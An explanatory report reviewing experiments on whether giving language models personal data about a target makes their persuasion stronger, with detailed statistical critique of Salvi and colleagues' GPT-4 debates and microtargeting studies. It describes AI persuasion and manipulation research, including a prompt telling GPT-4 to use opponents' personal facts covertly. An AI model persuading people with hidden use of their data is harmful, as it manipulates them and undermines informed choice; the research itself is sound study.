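# Does knowing the target make AI more persuasive? The experimental evidence

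## What counts as knowing the target, and how its effect is measured

Personalised AI persuasion means using a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to change someone's opinion or behaviour with arguments adapted to that person. Since 2023 researchers have run experiments in which the model receives information about the person, such as their age and party, a personality score, or a paragraph in their own words. The researchers then measure how much the person's opinion or behaviour changes. Some of these experiments show large effects, but in the largest experiment the information added less than half a point to the effect on a 100-point scale.

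Whether knowing the target makes AI more persuasive matters for AI safety as well as for advertising and election campaigns. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay addressed to AI safety researchers, argues for caution about advanced AI designs that rely on human models, meaning whatever a system represents about people, partly because a good psychological model of humans would make them much easier to manipulate. Experimenters can run a modest test of that idea on current language models by comparing how persuasive a model's arguments are with and without facts about the person it is trying to persuade.

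### Persuasion, manipulation and personalisation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

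Most experiments do not try to separate persuasion from manipulation. Researchers usually record how far an opinion moved, and an eight-point shift looks the same whether the person weighed good evidence or believed a false statistic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the shifts may come from honest argument, manipulative cues or both. Evidence about persuasion is therefore only indirect evidence about manipulation.

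In this report, the target is the person whose opinion or behaviour the AI is trying to change. A generic argument is a persuasive message or dialogue that the AI produces without information about the target. Personalisation means giving the model information about the target and having it adapt its argument accordingly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way, and includes information that the system infers. Microtargeting is the older campaign term for choosing or writing political messages to fit the data held on an individual or small group. Matching is the narrower practice of fitting a message to a trait such as personality or moral values.

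A model can have information about a person without adapting to it. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, readings of people's heart rate and pupil size, and asked four researchers to judge whether its replies adapted to the person's emotion. The judges saw adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, in 2.8% when it had only the readings, and in 7.1% when it had neither.

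### What an AI can know about a person

The simplest kind of knowledge about a target is demographic. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave the model its debate opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, collected people's hobbies and their line of work or field of study, and had the assistant draw its analogies from these.

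Personality scores and similar measures come from questionnaires and describe how a person tends to think and feel. The experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* covered political orientation and three psychological measures: the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), regulatory focus (roughly, whether the hope of gain or the fear of loss moves a person more) and moral foundations (which moral concerns, such as fairness or loyalty, matter most to the person).

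An AI may not need to ask the target for personal information. Salvi and colleagues list earlier research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and the pictures people liked on Flickr. Inferring a profile requires no effort from the target and may happen without their knowledge, but the profile can be wrong.

Stated reasons differ from other information about the target because they concern the belief under dispute. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked participants to rate a political statement and explain the rating in their own words, then put both into the model's instructions. With this information, a model can respond to the target's own argument, which it would have to guess if it were told only that the target is 54 and votes Conservative.

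Commercial assistants also learn about their users over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues reproduced this over five days by giving one chatbot summaries of its earlier sessions with the same person, while a second used an intake survey and a third retained nothing. The shortest-lived knowledge is of bodily state, such as heart rate and pupil size, which Wei and colleagues measured with a virtual-reality headset. These signals change during a conversation, so a model can use them to track a person's reactions from moment to moment, which it cannot do with an age or a personality score.

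### Three comparisons that reports often confuse

A persuasive effect is a difference between two groups of people, and everything depends on who is in the second group.

Many experimenters compare AI with no persuasion at all. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with an AI. They compared the average with that of a control group who had no such conversation. Without personal data, the AI moved people by 8.5 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the scale. But in the Gemini study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the measured effect is only what a conversation adds to the effect of reading the cards.

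Comparing AI with human persuaders shows whether it could do a campaigner's job. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, covering models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Newer models were more persuasive than humans in the text conversations reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), beating randomly recruited online workers by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6.

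To measure the effect of knowing the target, experimenters must compare personalised AI with the same AI without the personal data. The difference is called the personalisation gain. It cannot be found by comparing personalised AI with human persuaders or with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the gain was 0.43 percentage points, while the AI without personal data had an effect of 8.5 percentage points.

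Yazan and colleagues describe how adding a comparison group changed a conclusion about personalisation. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which participants received answers personalised to their stated preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group that received answers without personalisation, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

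In a conversation, a generic AI can still respond to what the target types, so comparing it with a personalised AI measures only the added effect of knowing something in advance. Some researchers also use a control called false personalisation, in which the message fits someone unlike the target. In both donation studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals did better than falsely personalised ones, but they beat generic appeals in only one. If false personalisation had been the only control, personalisation would have seemed to help in both studies, when in one of them the difference came from the harm done by a bad fit.

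These comparisons can differ widely. Suppose a city wants residents to support a new tram line, and researchers randomly assign them to four groups.

| Who talks to the residents | Average agreement afterwards (0–100) | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 50 | – |
| Human canvassers | 54 | +4 pp |
| AI without personal data | 62 | +12 pp |
| The same AI with each resident's age, education and party | 62 | +12 pp |

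The AI is three times as persuasive as the canvassers, but its personalisation gain is zero. If the researchers had left out the AI without personal data to save money, they could have truthfully reported that an AI with access to residents' personal details beat human canvassers by 8 percentage points, and most readers would have attributed the difference to the personal details.

In experiments comparing AI with human debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues traced the AI's lead largely to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation. An AI can make more claims without knowing anything about the target. It made about 37 per conversation, but about 12 when they held it to human message lengths and writing speeds. Under those limits, its 4.1 percentage point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

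### Units

Studies use percentage points (pp) to measure two different things. On an agreement scale, an average shift of 10 pp may mean that everyone moved ten points or that a few people moved much further. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of that size to someone mildly opposed to beer who talks to a barman and ends up lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. When the outcome is an action or a changed mind, one pp is one person in a hundred. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 pp, or about twenty extra signatures for every hundred people.

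A personalisation gain in stated opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour, so points on one measure should not be converted into points on the other. In the first of the two petition experiments, the effect on people's support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

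Other researchers use five- or seven-point scales, where one point is a quarter or a sixth of the range. Some ask people how persuasive they found the message, a measure that Hölbling and colleagues warn may overstate real influence.

To compare results across such different measures, researchers use standardised differences. They divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The result is Cohen's d, or Hedges' g when corrected for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The near-zero difference between AI and humans in the meta-analysis was g = 0.02. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a d of 0.2 would equal 5 pp.

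Odds ratios mislead readers most often. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it received their bodily signals, and in 12 of 46 when it did not. The odds were 25 to 22 (1.14) with the signals and 12 to 34 (0.35) without them, so the odds ratio was about 3.2, but people moved only about twice as often with the signals (53% against 26%).

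Later accounts of Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 debates have misstated both the unit and the comparison. The odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without any. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used this figure to plan the size of their experiment in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, but described it as an increase in the probability of persuasion from personalisation, which confuses odds with probability and leaves out the human baseline. Their own experiment cannot measure a personalisation gain either, since all of its AI conditions used personalised texts. When the AI and the human in Salvi and colleagues' debates were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, but the technology site Gizmodo reported that the AI was "64.4% more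 persuasive" than humans. The 64.4% is the 81.2% increase in odds expressed as a probability, since 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644.

In those debates, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% above the human baseline without personal data and 81.2% above it with the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so personalisation raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%.

How much to trust an estimate depends on its 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study endlessly and calculated an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the calculation held. The statistics *Appendix* of one open textbook warns that people often misread this as a 95% chance that any single interval contains the true effect. In practice, readers can treat the interval as the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and look at both ends.

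Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives the 48.7% increase in odds an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are consistent with personalisation slightly lowering the odds or more than doubling them. The 0.43 pp estimate from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues has an interval from 0.22 to 0.64 pp, which excludes both zero and an effect as large as one point on the scale.

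## When knowing a person can make a message more persuasive

Knowing facts about a person makes a message more persuasive only if those facts affect which message works best on that person. If the same argument works best for people of every age and party, a persuader who learns someone's age and party will use the same argument as before. Personalisation could therefore add as little as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured even if the AI judged people correctly.

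The gain from targeting is the difference between two averages. The first is the average effect when each person receives the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everybody receives the same message, and the persuader has picked the best one for that purpose. If τ(m, x) stands for the effect of message m on people with characteristics x, then

gain = E[max τ(m, x)] − max E[τ(m, x)]

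where E averages over the population and max picks the message with the highest value. In the first term the persuader picks a message separately for each kind of person, and in the second only once for everyone.

Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and a campaign has two messages, which move opinion by these amounts:

| | Group A | Group B | Average if everyone receives it |
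|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Message 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Either message yields an average of 6 points if sent to everyone. Sending message 1 to group A and message 2 to group B yields (10 + 8) / 2 = 9, so perfect knowledge of the groups adds 3 points. Campaigns usually have to guess. Wrong guesses move people in A by 4 points and people in B by 2, an average of 3. A campaign that guesses correctly 75% of the time therefore gets 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5, a gain of 1.5 points, or half the possible gain. At 50% accuracy the gain is zero, and below that the campaign would do better to send everyone the same message.

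If message 2 moved group B by 1 point instead of 8, message 1 would be best for both groups. Sending it to everyone would yield 6 points, as much as perfect targeting, even though it moves group A five times as far as group B. Knowing who belongs to A might still help the campaign decide whom to contact, but it could not improve the choice of message.

This second case also shows how easily an experiment can find a benefit that doesn't exist. If the campaign wrote message 2 for group B and believes it suits that group, researchers who compare matched messages with mismatched ones will find that the matched ones move people 5.5 points on average and the mismatched ones 3. Matching appears to nearly double the effect, but sending message 1 to everybody would have moved people 6 points on average.

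### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three Facebook advertising campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as liking. They used a database that paired the Likes of millions of users with their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. By aiming ads at people with such Likes, the researchers could reach mostly introverted or mostly extraverted audiences.

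In the first campaign they advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week, showing ads written for introverts and ads written for extraverts to both kinds of audience. The campaign produced 390 purchases from 3.1 million people. Per million people reached, the purchases were:

| Audience | Ads written for introverts | Ads written for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 159 | 81 |
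| Extraverted | 114 | 144 |

Matz and colleagues found that women were 1.54 times as likely to buy after seeing a matching ad as after seeing a mismatched one. The retailer made about 151 sales per million with matching and would have made about 136 by showing everyone the introvert ads, so targeting increased sales by about 11%. All of that gain came from the extraverted audience, where 117 women bought after seeing the extravert ads and 90 after seeing the introvert ads, a difference that could plausibly be chance. Matching had no effect on clicks.

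The second campaign, for a crossword app, used openness to experience, which is roughly a preference for novelty over convention. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the ad written for them and 0.41% after seeing the other ad. Among people high in openness, 0.48% installed it after seeing their own ad and 0.54% after seeing the one written for the opposite type. Overall, people who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. This effect was statistically significant, but the large difference among low-openness people was enough to make it so. The low-openness ad had the higher install rate in both audiences, though the two ads were too close to separate among high-openness people, so the company had nothing to gain from sending anyone the other ad.

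In their third campaign, Matz and colleagues advertised a mobile game whose usual audience was introverted. They replaced its standard ad, which promised "intense action", with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day. The install rate rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. The campaign had only one audience, so it is hard to know whether the new ad worked because it suited introverts or because it was a better ad in general, though the researchers cite further analyses suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

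Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2018, that Facebook had not shown the ads to people at random. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform's algorithm selects which members see each ad, favouring those who seem likely to respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery, and a difference in sales may come from the people instead of the wording. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a demonstration of this in a real campaign, and warns advertisers that comparing several ads with a platform's own testing tools does not support causal conclusions the way a randomised experiment does.

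Some of this bias would cancel out in Matz and colleagues' main comparison. If Facebook's algorithm found keener buyers for the introvert ads in both audiences, it would raise one matched figure and one mismatched figure alike. The bias would remain if the algorithm found especially good prospects for introvert ads among introverts, and such algorithms are designed to match ads to people. There are signs of uneven delivery in the crossword campaign, where one ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926.

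An advertiser also has to infer personality before matching a message to it. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, pooled 41 studies and found that online traces such as Likes predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, a correlation of about 0.22. If scores and predictions both follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size would let an advertiser correctly judge whether someone is more or less extraverted than average about 57% of the time. In the first example above, 57% accuracy yields 6.4 points, compared with 6 for sending everyone the same message and 9 for perfect targeting. Perla and colleagues concluded that once they accounted for flaws in study design, the effect of the whole process, from trace to tailored message to behaviour, was close to zero.

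Matz and colleagues had partly avoided the problem by choosing Likes from the extremes of each trait. This makes the guess more accurate but leaves out the many people in the middle. They also argued that their estimates were conservative because they used only one Like per person, and a full history would reveal more.

### Do political audiences need different messages?

Public interest in microtargeting grew after the 2016 US election, when it emerged that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. During that year's campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured how much audiences differ in their response to campaign ads, publishing the results in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch current presidential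 campaign ads or a car insurance ad. They tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

On average, an ad moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the estimate for voting intentions was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Effects varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points for opinions and 2 percentage points for votes, and sampling noise could account for most of that variation. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, as did people inside and outside the battleground states.

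Coppock and colleagues also showed how researchers could have concluded otherwise. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four: a large negative effect in early May, then a large positive one and two more negative ones in October. Theorists might then have looked to the ads, the audiences or the timing to explain the differences.

Democrats and Republicans could respond equally to ads on average and still be persuaded most by different ones. Coppock and colleagues found very little evidence that any particular combination of ad, sender, audience and timing had a large effect, which makes large differences of this kind unlikely. But they divided people by party and state, and did not test whether people with different personalities or moral values respond best to different ads.

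A direct test of targeting has to choose ads for people and measure the results. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) showed 1,500 people one of five anti-Biden ads at random during the 2020 election. A model learned from their answers which ad suited which kind of person, and then chose ads for 900 others. Jacobs-Harukawa defined the effect of targeting as the difference between these chosen ads and random ones. Random ads are a weak baseline because some of them are bad. In the second example above, where targeting is worthless, it would still beat a random choice by 1.75 points because it avoids message 2.

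Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, also used the harder comparison. In 2022 they surveyed more than 23,000 people and showed all but a control group video ads for either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or a universal basic income. From the answers they learned which ad worked best overall and which worked best for people with particular characteristics. They then assigned more than 5,000 new participants to a control group, a random ad, the best single ad, or an ad that a machine-learning model picked using one to four of the participant's characteristics.

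According to *Study*, MIT News' account of the work, targeting ads by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common campaign situation. Adding characteristics such as age, ideology and moral values brought no further benefit.

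More information about a person can never make the best possible choice of ad worse, but an extra characteristic improves that choice only where it changes which ad works best. If party already separates people who prefer one ad from people who prefer another, then ideology and moral values, which in the United States largely go along with party, will mostly lead to the same choice. Age would matter only if older and younger Republicans needed different ads.

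The other likely reason is that it is harder to learn which ad works best for each group when the groups are smaller. Suppose 1,000 people watch each ad, and their answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. Splitting them by one two-way characteristic leaves 500 people per ad in each group, and the estimated difference between two ads has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Splitting them by four such characteristics creates 16 groups of about 62 people per ad, and the standard error rises to about 4.5 points, which is larger than most differences between ads. A campaign would then often send people an ad that scored best in the test by chance. Machine-learning models reduce this problem by pooling information across groups, but they do not remove it.

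*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023), an experiment on energy-saving light bulbs, found that using more variables did help. It measured the average energy intensity of consumers' choices, where lower is better. Targeting with twenty facts about each person gave an estimated average of 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best uniform message. With ten facts, targeting lowered the average only from 1.87 to 1.86. A reduction of 0.01 can correspond to a cut of more than half a per cent in energy use, so the larger gain is worth having. However, these results are estimates from a statistical model, whereas Tappin and colleagues tested their choice of messages on new people.

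The absolute size of a 70% advantage also depends on how persuasive the best single ad is. If that ad moved votes by 0.7 percentage points, the average in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, targeting would add about half a percentage point. In a 2024 talk, *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, Tappin presented a simulation based on hundreds of experiments with ads that American campaigns had paid for. The simulation estimated that the persuasive effect of targeting is small in practice, and perhaps negligible given how campaigns currently work.

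### The benefit of a match and the harm of a mismatch

Psychologists have studied matching for far longer, and their results look more favourable. In *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experiments that matched messages to people's motives (their goals, needs or values). The experiments had 206,482 participants and were published up to the end of 2018. For example, a charity recruiting volunteers might tell people who want company that they will meet others, and tell people with altruistic aims that the work benefits society. Matching messages to motives increased persuasion by an average of r = 0.20 (a Cohen's d of about 0.4). Other kinds of matching, such as fitting a message to someone's age or to their beliefs about a risk, usually average below r = 0.10.

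The 0.20 effect is a poor forecast of what a persuader could gain from a stored profile, for three reasons. The effect was larger when researchers matched messages to the situation than when they matched them to lasting differences between individuals. It was also larger when they induced a motive in participants than when they measured an existing one. And it was largest when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, which is a kind of message few sensible campaigners would send.

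*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments on American adults designed to separate the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one. When the messages appealed to political values, the harm was larger. An appeal to conservative values reduced persuasion among liberals more than an appeal to liberal values increased it. The researchers conclude that neutral messages may sometimes do better than matched ones. Matching can do worse than a neutral message if the persuader misjudges too many people. For example, if a match adds 1 point to a neutral message's effect and a mismatch subtracts 2, more than two-thirds of guesses must be right for matching to do better.

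Personalisation does somewhat better in commercial advertising. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) pooled 53 experiments and concluded that personalised ads are generally more effective than generic ones. But a generic ad in an experiment may be one that nobody has tried to improve, so the advantage might be smaller against the best generic ad.

### What language models changed

Before language models, targeting mostly meant choosing from a short list of messages. Jacobs-Harukawa had five ads, and Matz and colleagues' beauty campaign had ten. People had to write and produce each ad, so even a campaign that knew four facts about every voter had only a few messages to choose from. A language model can write a new message for every person at almost no cost. Researchers soon had ChatGPT write ads for different personalities, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political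 microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that added people's own demographic details to the model's instructions and produced political messages on the spot.

Knowing a person can help more when there are more messages to choose from. Suppose all the messages are equally good on average, but each one's effect on a particular person varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A persuader who knew exactly which message suited each person would gain about 1.1 points from choosing between two messages, 3.1 from choosing among ten and 5.0 from choosing among a hundred. The first ten messages provide most of the gain from a hundred. If people's responses hardly vary, even a hundred messages add almost nothing.

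Language models can improve generic messages as well as personalised ones. American campaigns were already using experiments to find better single ads. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020 in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. With a language model, a campaign can draft hundreds of candidates for that kind of test, and the winner is harder for any personalised message to outperform. Language models could therefore make persuasion much stronger even if personalisation adds little.

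Finding out which messages work on whom has not become easy in the same way. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products through Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign has much more trouble finding out whether a voter changed their mind. Earlier researchers could show the same ad to hundreds of people before deciding who should see it. When a model writes a message for one person, there are no earlier results to use because nobody else has seen it. The model has to rely on what it learned in training about people in general and whatever information it has about this person.

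## Live debates in which GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, education and politics

In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Salvi and colleagues set up 600 short written debates with 900 Americans. The opponent was GPT-4 in half the debates and another participant in the other half. Half of each kind of opponent received six facts about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with these facts was clearly more persuasive than human debaters without them, but it is uncertain how much of its advantage came from the facts.

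### How the debates worked

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) is a working paper on the experiment's first 820 participants. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and let each person debate only once. Participants first supplied the six facts, which ranged from their age to their political affiliation. Software then randomly assigned them to debate either a human or GPT-4, with or without giving the opponent these facts. The researchers planned 150 debates for each of the four conditions. The software also assigned each debate a topic and told participants which side to argue, whatever they believed.

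The researchers chose the topics from 60 questions that people could debate without research, such as whether the United States should keep the penny. Twenty online workers rated each question. The researchers dropped the 10 on which opinion was most one-sided and then the 20 that were hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of 10 by how far the workers' opinions were from neutral.

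In the published article, Salvi and colleagues count these three groups as part of a 2 × 2 × 3 design: human or AI opponent, with or without data, and weak, medium or strong opinions on the topic. In the working paper, they had described a 2 × 2 design, which they said they had preregistered, or put on record in advance. Because the published design differs from that plan, comparisons between the topic groups are best treated as more exploratory than the rest.

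Participants had one minute at the start of each debate to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's opening and three to write a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. The researchers reversed the scale for people who had argued in favour, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. For example, if someone argued for school uniforms and their agreement fell from 4 to 3, this counted as a one-point move towards their opponent's side.

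GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, long since overtaken by newer models) received the topic, its side and an instruction to write only one or two sentences at each stage. In debates with personal data, the prompt also listed the six facts and marked political orientation as important. GPT-4 was told to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent, without mentioning any of the facts or revealing that it knew them.

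### Results against human opponents

Salvi and colleagues compared each condition with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. The table shows how much higher or lower the odds were that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate, given how much they agreed before it.

| Opponent | Working paper, 820 people (95% interval) | Journal article, 900 people |
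|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.7% (+26.3 to +161.4) | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.3% (−16.7 to +76.6) | +21.9%, not significant |
| Human with personal data | −17.4% (−46.1 to +26.5) | −15.7%, not significant |

All 300 debates with GPT-4 were already in the working paper, and the 80 people who joined later debated other humans. The close agreement between the two columns is therefore no evidence that the result would hold up in new debates.

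An 81.2% increase in the odds is a smaller percentage increase in the share of people who end up on their opponent's side. Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human without their personal data end up on that side, scoring 4 or 5 on the reversed scale. The odds are then 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 1.812 gives 1.21, which means that 55% of people would end up on GPT-4's side when it has personal data. Without the data, the figure would be 45%.

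The average movement was also small. In debates between humans who had no data about each other, participants moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on a five-point scale. They also moved away from GPT-4 without data and from humans with data. Only GPT-4 with data drew people towards its side, by an average of 0.14 points. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

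More than half of the 0.36-point gap between GPT-4 with personal data and the human baseline therefore comes from people moving, on average, away from their human opponents' positions. The 0.14-point shift toward GPT-4's position is also imprecise. With 150 debates and a standard deviation of 1.18 points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, so GPT-4 with personal data may not have moved people at all.

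### Where the 64.4% comes from

Press reports mostly used the 64.4% figure, which expresses the same result as a probability. It is easiest to understand with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone ends up on their opponent's side. Suppose we pair one person who debated GPT-4 with data and one who debated an uninformed human. At the illustrative success rates of 55% for GPT-4 and 40% for the human, only GPT-4 succeeds in about 33% of such pairs, only the human succeeds in about 18%, and both succeed or both fail in the other 49%. The 64.4% figure corresponds to GPT-4's share of the pairs in which only one succeeds, which is about 65% in this example.

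Excluding tied pairs, the odds that GPT-4 did better are about 33 to 18. This is the odds ratio of 1.812 again, and it corresponds to a probability of 64.4%. Participants actually chose from five answers, so this conversion is approximate and the result is probably a little too high.

The figure leaves out ties, which are common. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a summary for journalists, did not mention this exclusion and described GPT-4 as more persuasive "64% of the time". In the illustration, GPT-4 does better than the human in only a third of all pairs.

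Aliyeva's *GPT-4 neural network provides more convincing answers than humans during dialogue* (2025) and Open Forum's *ChatGPT me up* made the same mistake as Gizmodo and treated the probability as a measure of how much more persuasive GPT-4 was. This is like saying that a runner who beats a rival in 64% of races is 64% faster.

The figure in eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* comes from comparing separate debates with different participants, and nobody judged who had won a debate. The headline therefore suggests a contest that did not take place, though the article itself limits the figure to debates "with clear results".

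Open Forum also reported that GPT-4 without personal data was indistinguishable from humans, but the experiment did not show that they were equally persuasive. The interval for GPT-4 without data runs from 17% lower odds than humans to 77% higher, so GPT-4 could have a large advantage even without personal data.

### What the personal data added

Salvi and colleagues estimated that personalisation increased the odds of persuasion by about 49%. In 2025 they reported this gain as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error and put the P value at 0.07. If personal data made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

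The correction raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, which is not much weaker evidence, and left the estimated gain unchanged. But the researchers had used the earlier value to conclude that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. They removed that conclusion and now write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation.

The other results don't show whether the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans when it had the data and not significantly more persuasive when it didn't, but one estimate can fall just above the threshold for significance and another well below it while the difference between them is still within the range of chance. The human baseline was also more precise, because each debate between two uninformed people supplied two participants, while each GPT-4 condition had only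 150 participants in total.

In the illustration with a human success rate of 40%, having personal data raised GPT-4's rate from 45% to 55%. The 95% interval for the gain would put GPT-4's rate with the data between 44% and 65%, so the data could have slightly hurt GPT-4 or made it far more persuasive.

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues could reliably detect only a very large gain. Judging by the width of the published interval, it had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the personal data truly raised the odds by about 84%. The same chance of detecting a 20% increase would have required roughly 1,700 debates in each GPT-4 condition. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. The far larger experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

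Anyone can check the calculations using the code and data listed on the *DebateGPT* page of C4DT, a research centre at the Swiss university EPFL. A reanalysis could test whether the result depends on the statistical model, but only more debates would narrow the interval much.

Salvi and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4 used personal information better than people did. Having the information raised GPT-4's odds by 49% and lowered human debaters' odds by 16%, a ratio of about 1.8 between the two effects. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives this ratio a 95% interval from about 1 to a little over 3. Chance could therefore explain this difference too, though the estimate clearly favours GPT-4.

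The debates with personal data also used a different prompt, which explicitly told GPT-4 to persuade its opponent. In the other debates, the prompt told it to argue for its side and answer the main points against it, but did not tell it to change anyone's mind. Some of the 49% may therefore come from the instruction to persuade. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test GPT-4 with that instruction but without personal data.

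### What GPT-4 did with the six facts

If GPT-4 adapted its arguments to its opponents, the texts it wrote with their personal data should differ from those it wrote without. Salvi and colleagues analysed all the texts with two programs, and neither showed a visible difference. The first counts pronouns and emotional words and scores how analytical and readable a text is. The second detects social features such as trust, support and appeals to factual knowledge. Both programs did show differences between GPT-4 and humans. GPT-4 wrote more analytically and used more factual knowledge, while people wrote longer, simpler texts and referred to themselves more often.

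Salvi and colleagues hypothesize that the personal data affected which issues GPT-4 raised, not its style. Software that measures style would miss this. To take an invented example, GPT-4 might defend a basic income to a Republican as a way to cut bureaucracy and to a Democrat as a way to reduce poverty, in texts that are equally analytical and positive in tone. The hypothesis is plausible. To test it, readers who don't know which condition each text came from could try to guess the opponent's party from GPT-4's arguments.

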